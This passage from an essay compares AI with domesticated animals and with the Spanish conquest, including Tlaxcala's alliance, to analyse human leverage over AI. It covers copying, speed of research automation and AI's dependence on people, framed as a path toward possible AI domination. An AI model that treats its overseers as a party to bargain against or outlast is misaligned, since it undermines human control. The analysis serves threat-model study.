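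AI differs from both animals and empires because developers can copy it. They can run as many copies of a model as their chips allow, and deleting one has almost no effect on the others. Threatening a single copy would therefore give people little leverage, and they would have to threaten the hardware instead. Copies may also share the same goals and faults. Tlaxcala could appeal to the Spanish king against Spanish settlers, but people may find no such division among thousands of copies of one model. Copying also helps humans, because they can test one copy thousands of times and learn something about all of them.

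AI's speed makes the historical intervals a poor guide. The median gap between the first dated sign and domination was 17 years, but the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent in five months. Chip factories still take years to build, so AI could stop needing people in research well before it stops needing them in the physical world. People in construction and chip making may therefore keep their leverage longer than programmers do.

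AI also has no earlier way of living to return to, whereas wolves could hunt without people and the Spaniards had Spain. Today it would stop running if people withdrew, so its disagreement point is very poor, while most people could still manage without AI. Tlaxcala had a similar advantage over the defeated Spaniards in 1520 but lost it after the Aztecs fell.
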